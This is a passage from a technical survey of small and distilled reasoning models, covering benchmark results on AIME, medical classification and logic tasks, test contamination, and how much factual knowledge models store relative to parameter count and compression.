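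This is a comparison between a reasoning model and two general models, and a February 2026 post, *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, concedes that it "isn't quite fair". Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they gave all the models the same reasoning data:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MATH (%) | GSM8K, school word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 | 140 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
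| MobileLLM-R1 | 359 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 949 | 57.8 | 68.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 1,480 | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| SmolLM2 | 1,710 | 41.4 | 50.5 |

The 949M model's lead over OLMo 2 shrank to 4.8 points on MATH, so most of the original gap came from the reasoning data. It still beat both larger models, which the team credits to better pre-training text. Within the MobileLLM-R1 family, going from 359 to 949 million parameters tripled the MATH score.

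### Do leaked test problems explain the gains?

Contest problems and their solutions appear online soon after the contest, and Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models about seven months after AIME 2024, so the models may have been trained on its problems. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or solution, and took its training problems from contests before 2023. But it acknowledged that matching words this way misses paraphrases. It also had no control over the text Alibaba and Meta used to pre-train the models that became the students.

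*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found signs of leakage by giving models only the beginning of each problem. The base Qwen3 4B correctly answered up to 37.5% of the problems from AMC 2023, up to 10% of those from AIME 2024, and at most 3.3%, or one problem, from AIME 2025. The evidence of leakage is stronger for AMC 2023, although AMC problems are easier than AIME problems and so easier to guess. It is only suggestive for AIME 2024, where the model answered just two more problems than on AIME 2025.

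AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released its students. It is also newer than the base model, the teacher and the problems that Hu and colleagues used. The table compares the gains on the two contests. The scores for the two smaller students come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

| Student | AIME 2024 before and after (%) | Gain | AIME 2025 before and after (%) | Gain |
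|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 800,000 samples | 11.3, 28.7 | 17.4 | 5.7, 22.3 | 16.6 |
| 7B, 800,000 samples | 20.7, 52.3 | 31.6 | 8.7, 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 32B, 920 samples | 16.8, 61.2 | 44.4 | 8.3, 50.0 | 41.7 |

The gains on the new problems are nearly as large as those on the old ones, which is strong evidence that leakage didn't produce the gains. Leakage may still have raised the scores themselves. All six pairs of scores are lower for 2025, and the original models' scores roughly halved. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but R1's score fell by only about 5 points, to 75%. That may be because DeepSeek had cleaned R1's pre-training text, or because a stronger model is less affected by harder problems.

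Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the score from a single run is noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one of DeepSeek's larger Qwen students 25 times. The model averaged 70.0% on AIME 2024, with single runs ranging from 56.7% to 80.0%, and 51.1% on AIME 2025, with runs ranging from 33.3% to 60.0%. Reporting only the best run could make a 14B model appear to beat a 32B one.

Students that train on thousands of contest problems may learn habits that work only on such problems, and testing them on new contest problems would not reveal this. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested for it by rewriting contest problems as real-world stories. On one set, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 10.8% with the original wording and 1.7% with the harder of two rewordings. A version with further reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 30.4% and 9.2%. The extra training still helped after the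 rewording, but the tuned model did worse on the stories than the untuned model did on the original problems. The size of the drop may differ for students trained by distillation, but they practise on the same kind of problem, so I expect an AIME score to overstate how well they handle mathematics in everyday work.

### What size still limits in a student

Newer distilled models have scored higher than DeepSeek's at the same sizes. *AgentMath* (2025) lists results for NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models. The 1.5B version scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, the same as DeepSeek's 7B student, and the 7B version scored 84.7%, more than R1. NVIDIA released them after AIME 2025, so their training data may include problems from both the 2024 and 2025 contests. Even so, better training data raised a 7B student's score by more than DeepSeek gained by going from 7B to 32B.

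Above about 7B, a larger student is mainly more consistent on these problems. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek's students from 7B to 70B scored between 50.4% and 72.6%. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, they scored between 80.0% and 86.7%, and the 7B student tied with the 32B one at 83.3%. The smaller models often found the right answer, but less reliably. However, 64 attempts by a 7B model take about 14 times as much computation as one attempt of the same length by a 32B model. Even with voting, the 1.5B student reached only 52.7%.

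Smaller students also waste more of their output. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers were about twice as long as correct ones at 0.5B and 1.5 times as long at 14B. The small models often followed dead ends or restated the problem without making progress. Stopping them early saved computation, but the loss in accuracy offset the savings. Size also limits how many facts a student can store, but contest mathematics hardly tests this because the problems include most of the facts a solver needs.

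## Do distilled reasoning models keep their advantage on other tasks?

Distilled reasoning models usually don't keep their advantage on other tasks. When the task is to pick a label or find a fact in a document, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters tend to score well below ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. Those with 32 billion or more often score about the same as their instruction-tuned counterparts but write far more text. Small distilled models do well when developers train them on reasoning about the task itself.

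### A test on medical abstracts

Khalid and colleagues asked 19 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters whether an abstract links a pathogen to a disease. The models included 11 general-purpose models, three biomedical ones, four of DeepSeek's distilled models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Distilled and ordinary models got the same zero-shot prompt, which imitated a senior researcher instructing an assistant and required a short answer in a fixed format. Most models could write up to 300 tokens, and the reasoning models up to 1,000.

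The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

| Parameters (billions) | Ordinary model | Score | DeepSeek student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Qwen2.5 | 0.66 | Qwen | 0.50 |
| 8 | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | Llama | 0.60 |
| 22 | Mistral-Small | 0.81 | | |
| 32 | | | Qwen | 0.75 |
| 70 | Llama 3.1 | 0.76 | Llama | 0.77 |
| 70 | Llama 3.3 | 0.75 | | |
| 72 | Qwen2.5 | 0.81 | | |

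The two small students did much worse than ordinary models of their size. The 70B student did about as well as the ordinary Llama models, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Mistral-Small, with only 22 billion parameters, beat every student.

Size mattered more for the distilled models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3.1 by 0.02 and that of the distilled Llama models by 0.17. The correlation between score and the logarithm of size is 0.77 across the 11 general-purpose models but 0.58 across all 19, partly because of the biomedical models. Meditron, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.60, below every general-purpose model in the test, including one with 4 billion.

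### Why the small students failed

The 7B student labeled almost every abstract as describing a relationship, so its recall was 1.00 but its specificity, the share of abstracts without a relationship that it labeled correctly, was 0.00. The 8B student had the same bias, with a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.23, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.82. The scoring program could parse every zero-shot answer from all four students, so none of them lost points by running out of tokens, as the 1.5B student did on intent classification.

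Judging by the query times, some of the students may have barely reasoned at all. The 7B and 32B Qwen students took about 0.05 seconds per abstract, the same as Ministral 8B, an ordinary model that only had to write the short answer. The 70B student took 0.29 seconds, less than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B at 0.39, but it took 12.4 seconds when the prompt told it to work step by step. The times are noisy, though. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 0.5 to 7.2 seconds when the prompt gained three examples, so the conditions may have varied between runs.

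Distilled models lost much of their gains from distillation when they skipped their reasoning. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models on MATH-500 with their normal reasoning and with a prompt that made them skip it. Accuracy was about 10 points higher with the reasoning.

On the medical abstracts, however, prompts that should have encouraged reasoning had mixed effects:

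| Model | Zero-shot | Three examples | Six examples | "Step by step", no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student 7B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama student 8B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen student 32B | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama student 70B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (ordinary) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-Small 22B (ordinary) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

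The step-by-step instruction raised the 8B student's score almost to the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot score, but it lowered the 70B student's score. Six examples hurt the 32B student and both ordinary models in the table but helped every other reasoning model. The 70B student and QwQ-32B, which scored highest with six examples, took 15 to 20 seconds per abstract, so the examples may have helped them by triggering longer reasoning. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the gains of the 7B and 8B students, which took only about 0.1 and 1 second with six examples. Mistral-Small did as well as the 70B student and QwQ-32B with no examples, in 0.2 seconds.

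The students' starting models probably matter too. DeepSeek built the 7B student from a model specialized in mathematics, the 8B student from a base model, and the 70B student from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already instruction-tuned. The small students therefore had to learn most of their general instruction-following from DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, which were mostly mathematics and programming.

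The 7B student also did badly in other medical tests. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), it answered 50.4% of questions about patient records correctly, below ordinary models of similar size. The 70B student (94.8%) matched Llama 3.3 70B (94.9%). *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis* found that the Qwen students were about equal to the ordinary Qwen2.5 models at 14B and 32B but substantially worse at 7B.

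Small differences near the top of Khalid and colleagues' ranking mean little, because the labels used for scoring are uncertain. A second annotator relabelled 200 of the abstracts and agreed with the original label on 75% of them. Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50. Mistral-Small's recall and specificity imply that it matched the labels on about 81% of abstracts, more often than the second annotator did. Uncertain labels can't explain the 7B student's result, since it gave the same answer for nearly every abstract.

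### Students compared with the models they came from

A fairer test compares each student with its own starting model. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) does this for four of DeepSeek's students on three sentiment datasets. The models sorted film reviews into two categories, product reviews into five, and social media posts into 27 emotions. The table shows how many points the zero-shot F1 score changed from the starting model to the student.

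| Student | Film reviews (2 labels) | Product reviews (5 labels) | Emotions (27 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | -5.3 | -8.9 | -6.9 |
| Qwen 14B | -1.5 | -12.8 | -3.9 |
| Qwen 32B | -1.8 | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 70B | -0.9 | -18.4 | -4.6 |

The student scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest drop was at 70 billion parameters, so larger students don't always lose less. This drop also reversed the ranking by size on product reviews, where the ordinary 70B model beat the ordinary 32B model by 18.7 points but the 70B student trailed the 32B student by 4.9.

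Huang and Wang read the models' answers and concluded that the reasoning models often overthought. For example, a model might dwell on one complaint about a subplot in a clearly positive film review and then choose the wrong label. They also argue that reasoning helps more as the number of labels grows. The students' results support this only weakly, since the average loss was largest with five labels. The three datasets also differ in subject and style, so the number of labels may not explain the differences in results.

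Distillation can also damage skills that the training text doesn't cover. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two copies of the Qwen3 14B base model trained on mathematics problems. One copy learned from solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

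| Test, accuracy (%) | Base model | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

Distillation and reinforcement learning both raised the mathematics and science scores, but the distilled model lost 27 points on following instructions and almost 30 on common sense about time. Huan and colleagues found that distillation changed the model's word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, even on inputs unrelated to mathematics. Their training data contained only mathematics, whereas a quarter of DeepSeek's samples covered other subjects, so DeepSeek's distilled models probably lost less.

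Some larger students did come first on medical text. In *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), the 32B Qwen student had the best overall F1, 48.25%, at labelling messages between patients and their care providers. In *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, the 70B Llama student had the best zero-shot F1, 0.871, ahead of models adapted to medicine. Neither result shows that distillation caused the lead, but students don't always do worse at classification.

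### Thinking lowered scores on choosing a medical specialist

Patients with rare diseases often see several wrong specialists before they get a diagnosis. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could choose the right specialty at the first visit. They gave 14 models 629 cases and a list of 30 specialties, and ran each case five times. An answer counted as correct if it matched any specialty that two clinicians had judged suitable.

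Two sizes of Qwen3 came in both a direct-answer version and a thinking version, so parameter count was the same within each pair:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Direct answer (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 3 | 69.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 69.6 | 66.7 |

The 235B model is almost eight times as large as the 30B one. It scored 0.3 points higher than the 30B model when both answered directly and 22.9 points higher when both used thinking, so size again mattered much more among reasoning models. The thinking version of the 235B model took 162 seconds per case, compared with 40 for the direct version.

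On average, the 11 models without thinking scored 67.9% and the three with it scored 58.3%. Song and colleagues urged caution because only three models used thinking. Most of the difference comes from the thinking version of Qwen3 30B, and without it the gap would shrink from 9.6 points to 2.4. That model scored 25 points lower than the version without thinking, a drop large enough to suggest a specific failure, such as answers that ended too early or named no listed specialty. The safer conclusion is that thinking didn't help here and that the smaller thinking model was unreliable.

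### Unfamiliar reasoning problems

Classification may be a poor place to look for a benefit, because it often needs little reasoning. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) used logic problems instead. In the spatial version, each problem lists facts about regions, for example that region A touches region B and region B partly overlaps region C. The model must work out how another pair of regions relates, choosing from eight possible relations. The prompt includes a table of what follows from each pair of facts.

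A problem gets harder when the chain of facts between the two regions is longer, or when there are several chains that each rule out only some of the possible relations. With several chains, the model has to work through all of them to find the one relation that none rules out. A second version of the test uses 13 relations between periods of time, such as one period ending when another begins.

The researchers tested DeepSeek's 7B and 14B distilled Qwen models and OpenAI's closed model o3-mini zero-shot on 50 problems at each difficulty. The rows for several chains show averages over five difficulty settings.

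| Problem | Guessing | Qwen student 7B | Qwen student 14B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, one chain of nine facts | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Regions, several chains | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Time periods, one chain of nine facts | 0.077 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Time periods, several chains | 0.077 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The 7B student was mostly no better than guessing, although it solves more than half of AIME problems. The 14B student was a little better than guessing, even on several chains, although the paper's text describes both students as below chance there. On single chains, neither student did meaningfully better than ordinary models had done zero-shot.

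The students could write up to 8,192 tokens, but the 7B student typically wrote less when a problem had more chains. As the number of chains grew, both students' reasoning covered a rapidly shrinking share of them. Contest mathematics doesn't usually require this kind of exhaustive search, which may be why the training didn't carry over. The size of o3-mini is unknown, so the test can't show how large a student would have to be to match it.

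### Training on the task helps small models

In *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, found circumstances in which small distilled models do well. They used the British health service's web pages on 989 medical conditions and had GPT-4o write 1,000 messages from imaginary patients. For each message, a search program retrieved summaries of the five most relevant pages, and the model had to name the condition. The right page was among the five only 76% of the time, so no model could score above 0.76.

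To make a specialist student, they trained Qwen2.5 models using R1's reasoning on about 2,000 similar messages with the retrieved pages. They compared the result with s1.1, a model of the same size and family that other researchers had trained on 1,000 R1 solutions, mainly in mathematics.

| Model with five retrieved pages | Parameters (billions) | Correct condition |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist student | 1.5 | 0.53 |
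| Specialist student | 3 | 0.56 |
| Specialist student | 7 | 0.54 |
| Specialist student | 14 | 0.56 |
| Specialist student | 32 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, no reasoning training | 32 | 0.54 |
| s1.1, mathematical reasoning training | 32 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 | 0.56 |

Training on mathematical reasoning lowered the 32B model's score by 5 points, while training on the task itself raised it by 2. Training on the task helped the 1.5B and 3B models much more, which couldn't make good use of the retrieved pages beforehand. Afterwards, the 1.5B student scored within a point of the ordinary 32B model, and scores barely varied with model size across a twentyfold range.

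The specialist students aren't zero-shot models, because they trained on the task. The comparison also favours them, since the same program wrote the training and test messages. The team removed training messages that shared both a condition and a level of urgency with a test message, but a student could still have trained on the same condition at a different urgency. The retrieved pages also supply facts that a 1.5B model couldn't store. Without those pages, even the ordinary 32B model scored only 0.38.

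Chan and colleagues also repeated the s1.1 training at several model sizes and tested the results on AIME 2024. The 1.5B model got worse, and only models with at least 14 billion parameters clearly improved. A small model seems to need either many more examples, as DeepSeek's distilled models had, or examples similar to the task it will do.

### When to choose a distilled model

A distilled model works well for mathematics and other problems that take several steps, provided it has room to write them out. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, an ordinary instruction-tuned model is usually better for assigning labels or extracting facts. From about 32 billion, the two kinds are close enough that a trial on a few hundred real cases is a better guide than either the parameter count or a mathematics score.

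Larger models seem to gain more from reasoning. Huang and Wang also ran Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights for both. On the 27 emotions, thinking added 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters, 2.6 at 8 billion, 6.5 at 14 billion and 6.9 at 32 billion. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) found gains of 7 to 12 points for three frontier-scale models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on sorting astronomical observations into five classes.

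But thinking doesn't help every capable model on every task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that, with four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 0.952 without thinking and 0.886 with it on simple tasks about the letters in a text. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. The reasoning models scored clearly higher on one benchmark but lower in every pairing on another.

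*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested ten models zero-shot on five text-classification datasets, using several methods of prompting them to reason. The simpler methods typically improved large models by 1 to 3 points. The more elaborate ones often did no better than asking for a direct answer, and sometimes made small models worse. Many methods also used 10 to 100 times as many tokens, which matters when the gains are this uneven.

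The form of the answers also matters if a program has to read them. According to *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, DeepSeek's distilled models often turned an open question into a multiple-choice one while reasoning, then answered with the letter of an option that wasn't in the original question.

Distillation can also make a model's reasoning less reliable for people who read it to check the answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model's reasoning, step by step, before and after distillation. The model's final answers became more accurate, but the share of steps with factual errors rose by about 16 to 20 percentage points in most kinds of step, and by more in steps that proposed possible diagnoses. The increase remained even when both versions reached the right answer, so a correct diagnosis from a distilled model is weak evidence that its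 reasoning is sound.

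## Which abilities still depend on size?

Better training has let small models catch up with much larger ones on mathematics and many classification tasks. It has done far less to improve recall of obscure facts, which still closely follows parameter count. Small models also lose more of what they have learned when compressed.

### Facts take up space that skills don't

The method for adding two numbers is short, and a model that has learned it can use the same parameters for every sum. But a model can't use one method to work out every fact. For example, nothing else in its training text implies that Hunan Normal University opened in 1938, so the model has to store the year or guess it.

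*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, estimates the least information needed to store a fact such as a founding year. The year almost always lies between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 possibilities. Picking one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Better training can't reduce this, because the year can hardly be inferred from the rest of the text.

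On this view, some of a model's parameters store facts and the rest handle language and skills such as reasoning. Better methods have reduced the number of parameters needed for language and skills, which would explain the densing law. But the number needed for facts can't fall below the total information in those facts divided by the information one parameter can hold.

### How much can one parameter hold?

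Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on facts about invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, which together allow about 2 × 10^14 combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 10 million such people. They then used the probabilities each model gave to the correct names and details to calculate the least information it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter at every size, and no model exceeded 2.3.

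Models had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens. No rule predicts such sequences, so a model can do better than chance only by memorizing them. The team gave each model more and more data until the amount it memorized stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised this capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

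*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to small models that had to memorize random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on the kind of data and the training. The table shows what each estimate implies for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Bits stored per parameter | Upper bound for a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.75 GB) |
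| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits (0.9 GB) |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 25 billion bits (3.2 GB) |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits (0.7 GB) |

Fourteen billion bits would hold the details, though not the names, of almost 300 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Yet real 7B models fail on many facts that are in Wikipedia.

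A model can know far less than its capacity allows, partly because it also needs parameters for language and skills, and partly because much of its training text isn't worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this second problem by filling seven eighths of the training text with biographies of people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The model's capacity for the useful facts, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. At that rate a 7B model would store 350 million bits, enough for about 7 million of the biographies. When they put a special marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web page carries its site's name, capacity fell only by a factor of 2.

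In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues challenged the idea of a fixed rate. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times and tuning the training settings carefully. The number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. They concluded that earlier studies had trained too briefly and that language models may be able to store many more facts than those studies suggest.

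I doubt this result applies to ordinary language models. It counts only the parameters outside the table that turns tokens into numbers. In these experiments the table had a row for every person, place or thing in the data, so it grew with the number of facts. If we count the table, total size grows roughly in step with the information stored, as we would expect if each parameter stored a fixed number of bits. A real language model has a fixed vocabulary, so it can't gain a row for every new museum or town.

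### Rare facts need both repetition and size

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took two sets of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

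People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that repeating a fact in the training data causes the model to learn it.

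Larger models needed less repetition to learn a fact. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.98). But the slope was so shallow that, if the trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, almost six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. This figure isn't a forecast, since it extends the line far beyond the data and holds the training recipe fixed. The prompts also contained four solved examples, so these weren't zero-shot scores, although other numbers of examples gave similar trends.

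In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed the research and found that models still fail on rare, specialized and culturally specific knowledge, even though scaling has raised average scores.

Models store some facts about famous subjects more reliably than others. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models correctly answered 73% of questions about the names of prominent things, such as well-known bridges and museums, but only 47% of questions about when they opened. For obscure things, the figures were 30% and 26%. Few of the many texts that mention a famous bridge give its opening year.

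### A test made of facts that models can't work out

To measure how recall depends on size, Bojie Li compiled 1,400 short questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Of these, 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. GPT-5 wrote another 401, nearly all for the easier tiers because it couldn't reliably write questions about facts it couldn't recall. The remaining 97 were written by hand or carried over from earlier versions.

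Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing capability. Each question went into the tier of the weakest landmark that answered it correctly, or into the seventh tier if none did. Li dropped questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates. The last column below shows how much accuracy in each tier rises when a model has ten times as many parameters.

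| Tier | Weakest landmark that answers | Example of what a question asks | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the Enigma Variations | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The first year of the journal *Cancer* | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
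| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 2.2 |

The easiest and hardest tiers barely separate open-weight models, because nearly all models answer the easiest questions correctly and the hardest incorrectly. The average score across all seven tiers rises steadily with model size over a very wide range. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. An earlier version penalized wrong answers, but this changed after critics disputed its scoring.

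Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The expected score is about 38% for a 7B model, 54% for a 70B model and 69% for a 700B model. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The paper's error range implies that a new model should score within about 8 points of its expected score nine times out of ten. Pooled studies of other zero-shot tasks usually found that size accounts for only half to two thirds of the variation.

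Some of this tight fit comes from how Li built the test. Li chose questions that larger landmarks answer and smaller ones don't, which favors a strong link with size, and five of the six landmarks are also among the open-weight models used to fit the line. The fit barely changed when Li left out each model in turn (R² = 0.907), but the questions stayed the same, so this check doesn't remove the effect of how they were chosen. Li also excluded models that refused unusually often or that post-training had damaged. In a slightly different set of 100 models, size accounted for about 82% of the variation.

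Other tests of recall support the main result, though. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, also follow model size closely, and Li had no part in choosing the questions. The table compares SimpleQA with three tests that depend more on reasoning. The last column shows how much scores rise, at a fixed model size, for each month later a model is released.

| Test | Open-weight models | R² with size | R² of Li's probes on the same models | Change per month at fixed size (points) |
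|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

GPQA Diamond scores have the weakest link with size and improve fastest, by about 24 points a year at a fixed model size. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard tests because developers reported those scores and may have tested in different ways, while Li ran the probes identically on every model. SimpleQA's result also rests on only ten models. Even so, scores are less closely linked to size and improve faster over time on tests that rely more on reasoning.

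### Newer models of the same size recall no more rare facts

Li tested whether the densing law applies to factual knowledge, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose about 4.5 points with each doubling of size. If the law's doubling time of 3.5 months holds for facts too, a model of fixed size should gain 1.29 points a month.

The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (95% range -0.04 to 0.33), which isn't distinguishable from zero and is a tenth of what the densing law predicts. The upper end of the range is about 4 points a year, which a model would also gain by growing 1.8-fold. The data are therefore consistent with slow progress in storing facts, but not with the roughly elevenfold yearly gain that the densing law implies.

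Refusals could hide some progress. Developers have trained some newer models to decline when unsure, and a model scores zero on a question it declines, even if it could have answered correctly. In the paper, this effect is clearest in closed models. Between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the refusal rate on tier-five questions rose from 15% to 85%. If open-weight models have also started refusing more often, the true gain is larger than 0.13 points a month, though only a large increase in refusals would bring it up to 1.29.

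The result also reflects what developers have done, and they may not have tried to make models store more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with useless text suggest that cleaner or better-labelled training data could raise a model's recall without adding parameters. Perhaps developers have mostly selected text for reasoning and programming, which would improve GPQA scores far more than recall of a museum's founding year.

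### Total size governs recall and active size governs speed

In mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts recall better than active parameter count does. Across 41 such models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Both figures are lower than the 88% for dense models, probably in part because the mixture-of-experts models cover a narrower range of sizes.

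Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that a model can store facts across all its parameters even if it uses only a few of them for each token. They replaced part of each layer with 32 experts and had the model use one expert per token, so that only 8.8% of its parameters were active at a time. A dense model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as many facts. When each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, the dense model stored 1.5 times as many. The gap is probably small because different tokens go to different experts, and a question about a fact activates the experts that hold it.

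Active parameter count matters more for speed because it determines the computation per token. For the K2 Team's largest model, Li's line gives an expected score of 65% from the total count and 46% from the active count. The model should recall facts like a dense model with about 380B parameters while needing roughly the computation of one with 24B. Total count is therefore the more useful comparison for a buyer who wants broad knowledge.

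### Reasoning adds little to recall

Writing out steps can raise a model's score on contest mathematics by tens of points, but it can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the average score by 2.3 points and helped in 18 pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, at 17 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, at 11 points, largely because it refused more often when thinking.

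The gain was largest in the middle tiers and vanished in the seventh. One explanation is that writing helps a model recall facts it has stored but doesn't produce immediately. A small reasoning model should therefore have no large advantage over an ordinary model of the same size on these questions.

### What compression removes

Quantization can erase knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized models that already stored as much knowledge as they could. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect, but reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. For a full 7B model, the upper bound on stored knowledge would drop from 14 billion bits to about 5 billion.

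Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested the compressed model files that people download to run on their own computers. The 27 models had between 0.35 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model had to write sentences using each of 429 rare English words, such as "recondite" and "dirge", and define the word in a separate request. The most heavily compressed common format, Q2_K, uses about 2.6 bits per parameter.

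| Model | Parameters (billions) | Used the word, before and after (%) | Defined it correctly, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H | 1.0 | 91, 89 | 84, 48 |
| Granite 4.0 H | 3.0 | 93, 95 | 90, 82 |
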